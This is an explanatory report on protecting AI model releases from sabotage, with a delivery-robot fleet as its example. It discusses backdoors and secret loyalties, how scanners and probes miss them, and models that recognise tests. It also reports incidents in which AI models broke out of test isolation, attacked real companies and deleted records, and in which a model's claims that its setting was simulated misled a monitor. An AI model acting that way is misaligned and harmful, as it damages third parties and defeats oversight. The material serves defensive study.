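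The failure may be partly due to the loyalty being fragile. Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on data containing 3% to 12.5% harmful conversations. These models misbehaved in 55% to 65% of conversations written to trigger misbehaviour, but in only 3 out of 300 conversations with Petri, all at the highest level. Petri may have missed the behaviour because its style of questioning seldom triggered it. But a saboteur with better data could make the behaviour more reliable without making it easier to find.

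An auditor with a list of suspects could try every combination of politician and condition. With 50 of each and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 50,000 conversations, not counting repeats on a clean model. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is more hopeful, arguing that defenders have a starting point because a secret loyalty favours a particular actor. That would help when only a few people or companies could plausibly gain from corrupting a model, but much less with a delivery robot that rams people when it sees a certain pattern.

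#### Careless backdoors and training data

Careless saboteurs are easier to catch because their backdoors also respond to the wrong inputs. When Lamerton and Roger left the near misses out of the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in about a fifth of conversations that should not have set it off. They also planted a simpler backdoor, in which a fixed sentence about a sunset made the model declare its love for the politician. This worked every time after 896 training examples, but at around 1,024 examples the model also made the declaration in reply to 21% of other inputs. By 16,000 examples this had dropped to 1%.

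Twenty ordinary test questions would expose the backdoor about 99% of the time if it misfires on 21% of such questions, but only about 18% of the time if it misfires on 1%. Testers should therefore include many situations that closely resemble likely triggers, and run enough ordinary tests to find faults that occur once in a few hundred tries.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 conversations at random from each training set and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These counts are small, but one correct warning is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger caution that attackers may be able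 to hide a behaviour in data that looks innocent.

The delivery firm can use this check on a model it trained itself. A saboteur who swaps in a finished model is unlikely to supply its training data, so the firm should reject any candidate whose training data it can't find.

### Scanning a model from the inside

A tester who has the model's weights can examine its internal computation as well as its answers. One tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the numbers inside the network as it reads a prompt by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the model is about to misbehave. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when models like those in *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given one prompt that triggers the backdoor and one that does not, such a probe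 gives the first a higher total more than 99% of the time.

That figure doesn't give the rate of false alarms, which depends on the total the tester sets as the threshold for an alarm. Lamerton and Roger note that nobody has settled whether probes would also work on deceptive models trained against them. The probe responds to a prompt that contains the trigger, so a tester in quarantine still has to include the trigger in a test. Probes may be more useful after release, when the attacker supplies the trigger.

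Other scanners try to recover the trigger. Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes one that doesn't require the tester to know the trigger in advance. Poisoned language models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of these, then looks for fragments that disturb the model's internal workings and output in characteristic ways. This should work best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. A condition like "the user holds extreme views that favour this politician" can appear in many different wordings, so there may be no single phrase to recover.

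Most of a scanner's warnings can be false even when its error rate is low, because nearly all candidates are clean. Suppose that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one candidate in 1,000 has a backdoor. Out of 100,000 candidates, it will flag 90 of the 100 with a backdoor and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct. A platform that hosts models from the public would struggle with that many false alarms. The delivery firm might test 50 candidates a year and get two or three false alarms, which is few enough to investigate as long as nobody gets used to dismissing them.

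### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

Scanners may never find every backdoor, however much they improve. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected with any realistic amount of computing.

Their most general result is about testers who can submit inputs and see outputs but can't read the weights. Let h be an honestly trained classifier and ĥ the version with a backdoor. A tester D queries one of them and answers 1 if it thinks there is a backdoor. For every D that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time,

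| Pr[D^h = 1] − Pr[D^ĥ = 1] | ≤ negl(n)

D^h means that the tester is querying h, n is the length of the attacker's secret key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. With a long enough key, the tester is almost exactly as likely to flag the clean model as the compromised one.

The construction uses the same kind of digital signature that protects a manifest. The altered classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature on it. It gives the answer the attacker wants if the signature is valid, and the same answer as h otherwise. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the altered classifier and h differ. The attacker has the key and can add a valid signature to almost any input by changing it slightly. The proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not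 proved.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for much simpler models: a tester who can read the weights and the training data still can't detect the backdoor. In the main case, the trainer draws random features, leaves them fixed and trains a simple classifier on top. The attacker draws the features from a subtly different distribution and then trains honestly. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is hard. A similar result covers a network with one hidden layer of random weights, under a different assumption.

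Neither result implies that any existing model contains such a backdoor, or that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and in Lamerton and Roger's models are undetectable. The general result doesn't apply to a tester who reads the weights, because the signature check might be visible in them. The stronger result doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way, such as modern language models and the delivery firm's driver.

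Hashing also still works despite the theorem. If the firm trained h itself and recorded its hash, it can tell that ĥ is a different file without testing how either behaves. The theorem is more worrying for a firm that buys a finished model, because the seller may have planted the backdoor before anyone computed a hash. Testing outputs cannot rule that out, so the buyer has to rely partly on evidence of how the seller trained the model.

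### Candidates that recognise a test

A capable language model can often tell that it is being tested, and may behave better because of it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic used a stricter measure for the same model, counting only audit transcripts where signs inside the network linked recognition of a test to an actual choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the result as 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

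Bad behaviour in quarantine is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often attacked in simulations even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Developers should follow the paper's recommendation to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even if the model writes that it is in a simulation.

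### When the quarantine fails

Several developers found in 2026 that their test environments were less isolated than they thought. None of these incidents involved a substituted model, but they matter to a release because a candidate that can leave staging might also reach the registry or the signing system.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

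In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data and also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which gave it access to a security company. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January.

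Anthropic noticed none of this until it reviewed old test records in July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed either. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 records, missed the January case. Even a complete log can't stop an incident if nobody reads it, so the firm needs a person or a program to read its logs while a test is running.

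An automated monitor may also fail if it relies on the model's account of its actions. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 records, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50% of them. A monitor for quarantine should therefore judge a candidate's actions separately from its explanations.

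In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. That seems right for these four cases, but proper isolation requires more than closing a connection that someone left open by mistake.

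UK AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open to give agents the tools a real attacker would have. In 9 out of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most testing about two months later, after tightening internet access, starting to monitor tests in real time and reconsidering how it designs them.

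OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face from a supposedly isolated environment. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that four services were compromised, and cites security experts who think the most capable models may need a completely separate test environment. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

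Complete physical separation would be easy for the delivery firm, since its driver is a small file and the yard needs only a local network. It is harder for a developer whose model runs on hundreds of shared servers. But any developer can check its isolation. Before each session, a program inside staging should try to reach the internet, the registry and the signing system, and the tests should start only if every attempt fails. The program should keep trying during the session in case somebody changes the network.

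If a candidate escapes quarantine, the developer should stop the tests and replace every credential the candidate could have reached. Before any device downloads another update, the developer should also compare the files in the registry with their signed manifests, in case the candidate changed a file.

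## Deciding who may release a model

After a candidate passes its tests in quarantine, someone has to approve its release and someone has to send it to customers. If one engineer at the delivery firm can train a policy, approve it and sign its manifest, a single mistake or stolen laptop could put the opponent on 5,000 robots. Large companies can have this weakness too. Twice in 2025, one person acting alone was apparently able to change Grok's instructions.

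### Separation of duties

The standard remedy is separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. The engineer who trains a policy cannot approve it, and the person who approves it does not hold the delivery key, the private key used to sign releases. The robots check for that key's signature before they load a release. A bribed approver could then approve the adversarially trained agent but not ship it, and the operator with the delivery key could ship only what someone else had approved.

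The firm can enforce this in software by having the signing system check the provenance record and reject any approval from the account that started the training run. In a firm with four engineers, people can take turns at each job as long as nobody does two of them for the same release. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, guidance for a state government, lists development, testing and administration as examples of jobs for different people.

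Staff who administer access should not also administer audits, according to the entry from NIST's catalogue of security controls reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. Otherwise, an administrator could give themselves permission to approve, release the opponent and delete the log entry. The same entry says that separating duties reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion", so two colleagues who work together could still release the opponent.

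### Two signatures or more

Dual authorization requires two people to approve the same action. myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, a copy of another NIST entry, requires both people to have the skills to judge whether a change correctly implements what was approved. A second signer who can't read a test report still hinders a lone saboteur, but is unlikely to notice an honest mistake.

A threshold rule extends this to any k of n key holders. The table assumes that the firm can reach each holder 90% of the time and that each one independently misses a wrong checkpoint 10% of the time. In the last column, an engineer who hasn't noticed the mistake asks every holder and counts only the approvals.

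| Rule | Chance of reaching enough holders | Chance that a wrong checkpoint gets enough approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 8.1% |

Adding holders without raising k, the number of approvals required, makes it easier to collect enough approvals, including ones that should not have been given. The firm can avoid most of this risk by letting a single refusal stop the release until someone has resolved the objection.

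The firm can build a threshold into the keys in two ways. Each holder can have a separate key, and the robots can count the valid signatures on the manifest. Alternatively, the firm can split one delivery key into shares, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a threshold of two, the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on that line. Any two holders can work out the line and therefore the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. However, some computer has to reassemble the key to use it, and could keep a copy. Separate keys avoid this problem and show who signed, so they suit releases better.

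*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for developers defending against the most capable states, allows them to enforce two-person approval with either split keys or an approval workflow. A workflow is easier to set up, but whoever administers the software may be able to skip it. For operations on the weights of the most sensitive models, the standard also requires one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. It repeats NIST's advice to rotate the duty, which makes it harder for two people to plan a fraud together.

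### When the approvers share a dashboard

If three approvers each miss a wrong checkpoint 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they all rely on the same dashboard, and it shows a green tick beside a wrong checkpoint 10% of the time, all three will miss it 10% of the time. The second and third approvers then add no protection.

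Most real cases probably lie between these two. Let q be the chance that the dashboard misleads everyone, and m the chance that an approver misses the mistake for some other reason when it doesn't. Each approver still misses 10% overall, so q + (1 − q)m = 0.1. The chance that all three miss is

q + (1 − q)m³

| Share of each approver's misses that come from the dashboard | Chance that all three miss |
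|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.0% |
| All | 10% |

Even a small shared weakness therefore largely determines the result. In February 2025, thieves exploited one to steal about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to sign each transfer from the wallet, but the thieves had altered the web page that the signers used, so the signers saw a routine transfer and authorised a different transaction.

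The delivery firm should give each approver different evidence. One could compare the hash recorded by the test computer with the hash in the manifest, another could watch the robot in the yard, and a third could trace the file back to its training run. This takes longer than having all three look at the same green tick, but that may be little safer than having one person look at it.

### Where the keys are kept

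A hardware security module is a device that creates a private key inside itself and signs files on request without revealing the key. An intruder who takes over the signing server couldn't copy the key, so they would lose the ability to sign once the firm cut off their access. Until then, they could still get the module to sign the opponent, so the module should check the approvers' signatures itself before using the delivery key.

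Approvers can carry a smaller device, a security key that plugs into a computer and signs at a touch. Many of these keys have no screen, so the approver has to trust the computer to show what the key is about to sign. A key with a screen could display the hash for the approver to compare with the one in the test report. It should display the whole hash, because an attacker who had to match only the first eight characters could keep making tiny changes to the opponent's weights and expect to succeed after about four billion tries, which is easy for a computer.

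Key holders lose devices and leave the company, so the number of holders (n) should be larger than the number of signatures required for a release (k), and the firm should keep the devices in different places. The firm also needs a way to replace a lost key without letting one administrator appoint approvers. The simplest way is to store the list of accepted keys on the robots and require k current holders to sign any change to it.

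### Emergencies and records

NIST warns that waiting for a second person can be dangerous when public safety requires an immediate response. Suppose the firm discovers on a Sunday night that the driver brakes too late in fog. One person on call should be able to stop the fleet, because stopping doesn't install anything. Releasing a corrected driver could install the wrong file, so the firm might still require two approvers, instead of the usual three, keep the automatic tests, and have the permission expire after 24 hours unless the usual approvers confirm it.

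An attacker might invent an emergency to use this easier route, so every use should alert all the key holders. The firm should also count the uses. If engineers declare an emergency every fortnight, the normal process is too slow and they are using the emergency route instead.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the log for each deployment show who approved it, what testing took place and how the model is supposed to behave. The description of intended behaviour is the least common of these and perhaps the most useful. If a robot later hits someone, a line such as "stops for pedestrians at any speed" helps an investigator tell whether the robot was running the wrong model or the right one with a known limitation. The record should also contain the root hash of the manifest, the hash of the test report, the time, any objections, and whether the approvers used the emergency route. The approvers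 should sign the record so that nobody can later attach their names to a different release.

### Controls written against theft

Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise a model before it enters production, and someone independent to verify that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. They concede that many of their security measures slow developers down, and companies might not adopt them until researchers make them easier to use.

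*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), sets out five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below. It draws on interviews with 32 experts. The right-hand column lists measures that would also help to control releases.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Relevant measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who accessed the weights and when |
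| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically | Hardware security keys, and logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At least two approvals for changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | An enforced delay for review |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keys with no recovery route |

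RAND says nobody should be able to bypass the two approvals at SL3, whether through a "force submit" button, direct access to the files, or flaws in the approval software. Copying a full set of weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make copies. Releasing a model to a fleet means copying it thousands of times, so a developer could use the same rule for releases.

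However, RAND wrote the framework only against the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and some of its strongest measures do little against substitution. In one example, a server that holds the weights can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, so a thief would need many years to extract a model of several terabytes. A thief could extract the delivery firm's 640-kilobyte driver in under two hours. More importantly, a limit on outgoing data doesn't stop a saboteur from bringing weights in. The SL5 rule against key recovery could even cause harm, because a firm that permanently lost its delivery key would be unable to send its robots a safety fix.

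RAND acknowledges the gap. It recommends comparing security software with a read-only, hashed reference copy, and notes that developers could extend this to protect the integrity of the whole system. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the levels to research know-how, but again to protect against theft and leaks. Thiergart and colleagues do include integrity among their aims. Their draft allows only tested and signed code to run on systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights, and bans writing code interactively on those systems. They are planning for 2028 or 2029, and the rules would probably be too expensive for a firm that makes delivery robots.

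### Executives, stolen credentials and AI agents

Banerjee and Aarne compare the danger from executives to the scandals at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen. The Volkswagen case is the closest parallel to a release problem. Its diesel cars ran software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution fully only during the test. The company had installed that software itself, so if a rule had required two employees to approve each release, both might have approved it anyway.

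An executive who can't bypass the approval system may still be able to dismiss the approvers and appoint friendlier ones. RAND's requirement for an executive's signature restrains junior staff but not the executive. At SL4, RAND also calls for a security team with the power to refuse compromises, and for vetting investors and others with influence. A developer could go further by giving one of the required keys to somebody it can't dismiss, such as an outside evaluator. This would slow releases and add one more organisation that could leak or lose something.

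Requiring two approvals protects against a thief who has one approver's password, but not if a single administrator can reset both approvers' accounts, because the thief can then target the administrator. Resets should therefore require a second person, a waiting period and a warning to the account's owner. At SL2, RAND requires staff to use a hardware security key for each sensitive action, or again after a short interval such as 60 seconds. This limits what a thief can do with a laptop left open, though malware on it could wait until the owner next touches the key.

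AI agents increasingly do the work around a release, such as running tests, assembling manifests and writing summaries for approvers. Thiergart and colleagues classify misaligned or compromised models as a kind of insider threat, but leave measures specific to such models for later versions. The following rules would suit the delivery firm.

An agent may prepare a release but should never hold an approval key. If it also carries out the release, its account should be able to deliver only a manifest that already has enough human signatures, so that an attacker who takes control of the agent through a planted instruction gains little. The approvers should get the hash and test results directly from the test computer, because a compromised agent could mislead all of them if they relied on its summary. Two agents built on the same model should not count as independent reviewers, since they are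 likely to make the same mistakes. An agent can still be useful as a reviewer that can block a release but not approve one, since the worst it can do in that role is cause a delay.

People also need time to review what agents prepare. If an agent submits 40 releases a day, the approvers will probably start signing without looking, so a daily limit would help.

### Whether the defenders have the advantage

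There is good reason for optimism about defending against insiders. Few people have the access needed to corrupt a release, so investigators start with a short list of suspects. Defenders can rehearse the sabotage on a copy of their own model and learn what traces it leaves. A saboteur who uses an AI agent has to give it instructions, which the developer can log. Once the developer traces an attack to an employee, it can permanently end that person's access. One saboteur is also unlikely to control several developers, so Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from more than one and use them to check each other's work.

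A pessimist would say that an organization's leaders can undo most of these safeguards, because they choose who reads the logs, who investigates and who approves. They may even have the authority to openly approve a corrupted model under a false description, and checking the model's identity would not reveal that the description was false.

The optimists seem right about engineers, contractors and outsiders, who have to work within rules that others set. Against a chief executive, the same controls mainly increase the number of people the executive must deceive, bribe or frighten into silence. That still matters, because any of them might talk. But if the executive can rewrite the rules, only someone outside the company can enforce them, whether a customer, a key holder or a regulator.

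### What the law requires

Four sets of rules bear on this, though none sets a minimum number of approvers inside a company.

| Rules | Application | Changed model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 156 | In force since January 2021. In the EU, compulsory for new types of car, van, bus and lorry since July 2022 and for all new ones since July 2024 | Yes, as digital data |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Originally from 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU has moved to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Yes, explicitly |
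| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Yes, mainly as data |
| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Revised version in effect since 25 January 2023 | Yes, if the change is substantial |

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in the Official Journal of the European Union, defines software as digital data and instructions, so new weights count as an update even if the code stays the same. A change of settings also counts. The regulation lists what a manufacturer must document for each update, including its purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it has passed verification. The manufacturer also keeps a register of software versions with data for checking their integrity, such as hashes. Like a signed manifest, the register would help expose a model that someone swapped after approval, but not one that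 the manufacturer registered by mistake.

For trailers, *What is R156?*, a page from the parts supplier Haldex, gives EU dates of July 2024 for new types and July 2026 for new registrations. The rules are still changing, and GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, lists a 2026 proposal to align the official guidance with a first series of amendments. The regulation covers road and farm vehicles, so pavement robots probably fall outside it.

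Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. Where appropriate, developers must address attacks that include the poisoning of training data and pre-trained models. The article's main security duty covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system, which fits an outside attacker better than an executive. The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Developers can check the latest consolidated text for the dates that apply to their products.

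The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with a data connection sold in the EU, so it would probably apply to the delivery robots if the firm sold them there. Cars under the EU's vehicle approval rules are exempt. The Act requires products to protect stored data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes. This includes a file of weights, which is stored data, even though the Act defines software as computer code. Manufacturers must already give an early warning of severe security incidents within 24 hours. An attacker's swap of the driver for the opponent would probably count as a severe incident because it damages the product's ability to protect important functions, even though the opponent contains no malicious code.

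Directive 3000.09, an internal policy on autonomous weapons, comes closest to a threshold rule. It binds the Pentagon but not companies directly. Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before it enters service. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets differ substantially from those already reviewed. Retrained weights could meet that test, though how large a change counts as substantial is open to argument. Smaller changes still require testing to confirm that safety features work as before. Designers must also guard against failures caused by enemy infiltration of the supply chain. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

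## Checking which model is running

Suppose three people at the delivery firm have approved version 13 of the driver and signed its manifest. Every robot can check the signature, but the manifest for version 9, which the firm withdrew because it braked too late in fog, has a valid signature too. An attacker who can't forge anything could still send robots the old release or block the new one. A robot therefore has to check that a release is current as well as genuine. A server in a data centre has to keep running the right model for months after loading it. A customer who rents a model usually can't check its files or signatures.

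### Updates for machines in the field

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for delivering software updates safely. It builds on work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in every popular Linux package manager (a program that installs and updates other software). TUF works the same way whatever the files contain, so it suits model weights as well as programs. It divides signing among four roles with separate keys, which limits the damage someone can do with one stolen key.

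| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file that machines may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets lists | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, signed again at short intervals | Online |

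Every signed list has a version number and an expiry date. A forged update fails because the attacker doesn't have the targets key and so can't add the opponent's hash to a list the robot accepts. The robot stores the version number of each list it accepts and rejects any later list with a lower number, which prevents a return to an old version.

The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining genuine parts that don't belong together. If the camera's supplier signs its own targets list, for example, an attacker might pair the firm's new list with the supplier's list from last year. The robot would reject the old list because its version number differs from the one in the latest snapshot.

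An attacker who blocks the robot's connection can withhold an update, and no signature can prevent this. But if the attacker keeps sending old lists, the timestamp expires and the robot can report that something is wrong. This requires a machine that keeps signing new timestamps even when there is nothing to release. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes these "heartbeats" as by far the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a fairly narrow threat. The threat seems less narrow for a fleet of vehicles, where the withheld update might fix braking in fog. However, if the signing machine is down for long enough, every robot will report a possible attack.

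A good design can also fail through a programming error. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in the Go implementation of TUF, which checked for old versions incorrectly and so let an attacker force machines to install them. Before relying on any such software, the firm should send a test robot an expired list and an old release and confirm that it rejects both.

### One update to a delivery robot

Vehicles don't all need the same files, so a server has to work out automatically which files each one should install. To do this, the server needs online signing keys, which thieves can reach more easily than offline ones. Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, therefore uses two repositories. People manage the Image repository, which holds the files, and sign its targets lists with offline keys, perhaps once or twice a month. The automated Director repository chooses files for each vehicle and signs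 its choice with online keys. The vehicle's main computer installs a file only if the two repositories agree on it.

An update from version 12 to version 13 of the driver would go like this:

1. The robot signs a report containing the hash of each file it has installed and a number it has never used before, and sends it to the Director.
2. The Director checks the signature, compares the report with its inventory and signs an instruction for this robot to install the file with the hash 7c41e09a.
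3. The robot gets the time from a secure source and checks the Director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets lists in turn.
4. It checks the same four lists from the Image repository. Both repositories must give the same length and hash for the file, as well as the same hardware model and release counter, a number that the firm raises with every release.
5. The robot downloads the file and confirms that its hash is 7c41e09a and that the counter has not gone down. It installs the file while parked.
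6. It sends the Director a new signed report.

The final report records which driver each robot has installed. The firm can also use this record for the register of versions that UN Regulation No. 156 requires of carmakers. The report is weaker evidence if someone has broken into the robot, because an attacker with the robot's own key can sign false reports.

Suppose a thief steals the Director's targets key and can alter the robot's network traffic. The thief signs an instruction to install the opponent, b3f07d12. The robot looks for that file in the Image repository's lists, finds no match and rejects it. If the thief chooses version 9 instead, the robot rejects it because its release counter is too low. The thief can still instruct the robot to install genuine files that don't work together, which could stop the robot or make it behave oddly.

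Some of a vehicle's smaller computers, however, are too slow to check all these lists, so Uptane lets them check only the Director's targets list. If the robot's motor controller is one of these, a thief with the Director's key and access to the robot's internal wiring could install any software on it. The firm should pay for a controller that can do the full check, because protecting the driver does little good if someone can replace the software that carries out its commands.

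An attacker gains less by stealing one of the Image repository's targets keys. Uptane suggests requiring signatures from three of four keys for that role, and from five of eight for each root role.

Uptane's designers assume that an attacker may control either repository but not both. Even an attacker who breaks into both servers can't sign the opponent if the Image repository's targets keys are offline, as they should be. But if the attacker also gets three of those four keys, or the firm left them on the server for convenience, the attacker can add b3f07d12 to the Image repository with release counter 14 and have the Director order it for all 5,000 robots. The robots will install the opponent because the lists agree, the hash matches and the counter has gone up.

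| Attack | Attacker controls only the network | Attacker also has the Director's online keys | Attacker also has enough Image repository keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged driver | Blocked | Blocked | Installed |
| Old driver | Blocked | Blocked by the release counter | Installed under a new counter |
| Incompatible files | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| Withheld update | Noticed after about a day | Possible until the root list expires, perhaps a year | Possible until the root list expires, perhaps a year |

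The times in the last row are based on Uptane's examples, in which the Director's online lists expire after a day and root lists after a year. An attacker with the online keys can keep signing new statements that no update is available.

To recover, the firm uses its root keys to replace the stolen ones, restores the Image repository from an offline backup and updates every robot by hand. Uptane recommends the manual update because, without special security hardware, it is hard to confirm that a remote repair has worked on a machine the attacker controls. At ten minutes per robot, updating 5,000 robots would take about 830 hours.

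Like any check of signatures, Uptane doesn't help if the firm signs the wrong model by mistake or a saboteur corrupts the build.

### Robots that miss updates

A robot that spends three weeks in a repair shop will return with expired lists and perhaps with keys that the firm has since replaced. If it has root list 4 and the current one is 7, TUF has it catch up by downloading lists 5, 6 and 7 in order. Each must have enough signatures from the keys in the previous list and enough from the keys in the new one. Lists 5 and 6 can be expired, but list 7 must still be valid.

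Until the robot updates, it still trusts the old keys. If the firm replaced its root keys because a thief had stolen enough of them to sign a new list, the thief could give the returning robot a false list 5. After such a theft, the firm should update absent robots by cable at the depot before letting them connect to anything else.

The robot's clock can also be wrong after a long absence. Expired lists will look valid if a flat battery sets the clock back, but if it runs ahead, valid lists will look expired and the robot won't update. Uptane therefore requires a secure source of time, and its computers reject a time earlier than the last one they accepted from the same source. It advises against using GPS for this, because civilian GPS signals are easy to fake.

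Expiry dates control what a robot installs, but TUF leaves the firm to decide what the robot should do when it can't update. Without such a rule, a robot in an underground car park could go on using a withdrawn driver for weeks. The firm could program robots to slow down after a day without fresh lists and to park after three days. A shorter limit removes a bad driver sooner, but a server failure or network jamming could then halt the whole fleet. The firm should record any robot that hasn't reported recently as running an unknown version, even if the Director sent it the right one.

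### Servers in a data centre

A server has a reliable connection and plenty of computing power, so a developer can check it more thoroughly than they can check a robot. The checks can begin when the server starts, using secure boot. The processor contains a public key that nobody can change. The processor uses this key to check the signature on the first program it runs, that program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. If a signature is invalid, the server stops. Ordinary secure boot doesn't check a model's weights, so the developer has to add two more checks. The operating system checks the serving program, and the serving program checks the model against its signed manifest.

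Secure boot protects the machine but gives little evidence to anyone outside it. Attestation does this with a security chip that has a register to which software can add but which it can't overwrite. Before each component starts, the one already running hashes it and updates the register:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

H is the hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other. The serving program finishes by adding the hashes of the weights, the system prompt and the settings. The final value depends on every component and their order, so loading the opponent at any step changes it.

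Another machine then sends the server a random number. The chip creates a report by signing that number and the register's value with a private key that never leaves the chip. The other machine calculates the value expected for the approved release and compares it with the one in the report. Because the random number is different each time, a server can't reuse an old report. The developer can also encrypt the weights and send the decryption key only to a server with the right report, so that a machine with altered software can't load the model.

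A dishonest company could keep one correct server to answer these requests and send customers to other machines. To prevent this, the signed report should include the public key for the customer's encrypted connection, so that only the server that made the report can read the customer's messages. Attestation also depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Someone with physical access to the machine who extracted the key could sign any report they liked.

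#### Between the check and the use

Checking a file is useful only if the server then loads exactly what it checked. Suppose the server spends 12 seconds hashing a 14-gigabyte model, finds the hash correct and reopens the file to load it. An intruder who can write to the disk could replace the file between the check and the load. To prevent this, the server should read the file into memory once, hash that copy and load the model from it. Alternatively, it can check every block against a tree of hashes, like the one in *Sentry*, each time it reads from the disk.

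When the serving program loads the weights, it may reduce their precision, split them among several graphics cards, or rearrange them so that the cards can multiply them faster. A hash of the weights in memory would then differ from the hash in the manifest even though nothing is wrong. The developer can instead load the approved file on a trusted server with the same software and settings, hash the weights on each card, and use those hashes as the reference.

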